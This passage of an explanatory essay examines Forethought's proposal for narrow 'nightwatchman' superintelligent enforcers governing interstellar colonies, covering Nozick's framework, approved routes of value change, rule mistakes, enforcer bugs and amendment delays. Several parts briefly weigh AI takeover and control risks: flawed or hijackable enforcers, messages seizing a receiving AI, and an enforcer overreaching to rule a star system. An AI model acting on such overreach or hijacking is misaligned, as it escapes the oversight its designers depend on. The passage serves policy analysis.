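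Stone remarks that the requirements about knowledge, observation and power "basically describe God", and admits that his system has "very authoritarian vibes". He hopes that a long reflection might reconcile it with freedom or find a better alternative. He also suggests that the system might include a way to let someone end civilization if it failed to prevent astronomical suffering. This exception would be dangerous, because an enforcer that misjudged how much a civilization was suffering could destroy it by mistake.

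Aviel Parrack had long opposed strong space government because of the risk of tyranny, but came to think a safe version might be possible. He imagines enforcers with a great deal of power but few privileges and very little discretion in using it. Everyone else would have much more freedom but no means of overpowering anyone. He would give power to AIs that have proved trustworthy instead of to whoever competes best for it.

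Jacob Watts, another commenter, suggested weaker monitors that would alert others instead of using force, and would immediately delete any information unrelated to a dangerous weapon. This would protect privacy, but Stone doubted that help could arrive in time to stop someone from triggering vacuum decay. An alert could still be useful against slower harms. If a branch began to torture its inhabitants, its neighbors might be able to stop it after decades instead of millennia, though only by risking a war.

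### Nozick's framework for utopia

Forethought takes the word "nightwatchman" from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that such a state could provide a "framework for utopia". He thought people differ too much for one kind of society to be best for everyone, so they should be free to found many kinds and move between them. A community could have strict rules for its members, but it couldn't attack its neighbors or force anyone to join or stay.

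Common rules would allow branches to have very different values. Nozick distinguished utopians who would force everyone into their ideal community from those who would only try to persuade them, and his framework permits persuasion but not force. A branch could therefore broadcast its moral arguments across the galaxy, but it couldn't conquer anyone who rejected them. A message that took control of the receiving AI would presumably count as force, though it might be hard to distinguish from a very persuasive argument.

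Nozick's framework depends on people being able to leave, so it would let the comfortable but confined inhabitants of the Tau Ceti branch go elsewhere. The three rules that Forethought proposes would not clearly protect them, because nobody has stolen from them and they aren't suffering on an astronomical scale.

Leaving would be easiest for digital inhabitants, since they could be transmitted from Tau Ceti to another star by radio and the journey would seem instantaneous to them. They would still need a branch willing to receive them, which a local enforcer couldn't guarantee even if it guaranteed access to a transmitter.

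A branch could also create minds that never want to leave. Nozick saw a similar problem with children, and thought a community must somehow let them know what other ways of life were available. This knowledge might not help a mind designed to be content with servitude. A right to leave protects those who are able to want to leave, so the founders might also need a rule about what kinds of mind a branch may create.

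### Fixing everything except approved routes of change

Common rules limit what branches do but allow their values to change for any reason. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cautiously favor an arrangement that would also restrict those reasons, by letting values change only through approved sources such as voting or moral reflection.

Suppose the founders approve both of these sources. The Proxima branch would be allowed to start valuing freedom after considering a good argument, but the Tau Ceti branch wouldn't be allowed to start valuing ore just because it had spent ten thousand years mining. Each branch would enforce this on itself, for instance by asking a copy of the original mind whether a change had followed the approved procedure. The branches might still end up with different values if they considered different arguments or their inhabitants voted differently.

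The procedure has to tell reflection from drift, which is hard when a branch's conclusion depends on the order in which it heard the arguments. A stricter judge would reject more drift that came with a plausible excuse, but also more real moral discoveries.

If the inhabitants are digital, a faction could win a vote by making a million copies of its members. The founders would need a rule about which minds could vote, and that rule would depend on moral views that might be wrong. They would also have to decide whether a majority could vote to abolish voting. Allowing this might let one bad decision permanently end the approved way of making changes, but forbidding it would permanently fix at least one of the founders' own values.

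Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability of this kind may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later. A society that can revise everything can also remove the rules that keep it open to revision. Part of the choice is therefore which few things should be hardest to change.

### Mistakes in the rules

If the people who write a common constitution or a list of approved routes are wrong, every branch would share their mistake, and enforcers built to resist interference would protect it. Forethought recognizes that its proposal is a lock-in event and that it gives the whole civilization a single point of weakness.

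One reply is to have few rules. If each rule has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, a code of three rules has a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a code of 100 rules has a 99.4% chance. A short code also leaves most moral questions to the branches, so a mistaken answer to one of them wouldn't necessarily spread everywhere. But a short code could omit a danger the founders hadn't thought of, and every nightwatchman would then ignore it.

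Some short rules also depend on answers to difficult questions. A nightwatchman has to understand physics to enforce a ban on triggering vacuum decay, and a ban on astronomical suffering requires it to know which minds can suffer. If the founders wrongly believed that a certain kind of digital mind felt nothing, every branch could legally fill its star system with such minds in agony. If they made the opposite mistake, enforcers everywhere might forbid harmless work.

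Even if the rules are right, the enforcers might all share a software bug. Forethought suggests designing them in different ways, but points out that more designs make it likelier that at least one is faulty. If each of ten designs independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6%, and one rogue branch might be enough to destroy everyone.

The founders could reduce this problem by putting several designs in each star system instead of giving different systems different designs. If three independently designed enforcers decide by majority, at least two must be flawed for enforcement to fail. With a 1% chance of a flaw in each, that happens about 0.03% of the time. This calculation assumes that the designers don't make the same mistake, but today's AI judges often make the same mistakes as each other. Three correct designs would also still enforce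 a bad rule.

### Amending the rules across light-years

The founders could let later generations correct a bad rule. Forethought proposes that the nightwatchmen accept changes from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote. Stone imagines an update that spreads from a central authority at the speed of light. He told Parrack that there is a trade-off between making known disasters impossible and remaining able to respond to new knowledge.

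An order from home reaches a branch after one crossing, but a vote takes three, because home has to announce it, receive the ballots and send out the result.

| Most distant branch included | Time for an order from home to arrive | Time to hold a vote and send the result |
|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 13 years |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| A star 100,000 light-years away | 100,000 years | 300,000 years |
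| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 7.5 million years |

If the founders let the home government issue orders alone, corrections would come faster, but the branches would have less protection if that government were corrupt or mistaken. If the founders required a vote of every branch, a cruel rule could remain in force for hundreds of thousands of years after everyone had learned that it was wrong. As a compromise, each branch could relax some rules for itself, but would have to keep the rules against disasters that could spread until every branch had agreed to relax them.

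An enforcer also has to decide which messages to believe. An enemy could switch it off by radio if it accepts updates too easily, but a genuine correction may never get through if it demands too much proof. Cryptographic signatures could help it check who sent an update, but not whether the sender still had good values.

Communication delays are especially dangerous when someone discovers a new way to destroy everything. If Proxima discovers one and broadcasts a warning, Tau Ceti might discover it independently before the warning arrives. If the two branches reason alike, they might well discover it at about the same time. The warning also can't outrun a bubble of vacuum decay. Forethought therefore suggests waiting to expand until technology is nearly complete, so that the founders already know most of the dangers and rarely have to update the rules about them.

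That would not remove the need for moral updates, since scientists could finish physics without settling which minds matter or what people owe them. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some branches beyond the reach of any message from home. Those branches would have to either keep the last rules they received or have the authority to amend them.

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might instead switch themselves off once settlers had claimed every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. By then, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer destroy the others. If most lives come after that point, only a small share of people would ever live under surveillance.

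This would correct a mistake very late. It would also leave the inhabitants of each galaxy exposed to disasters that began there, because gravity would still hold its stars together. Forethought also admits that nobody would remain to prevent astronomical suffering.

Forethought's support for the proposal depends on whether engineers can prove that a nightwatchman superintelligence would enforce only its narrow code. If they can't, Forethought would probably oppose the proposal, because a superintelligence strong enough to stop any crime in a star system could also rule that system.
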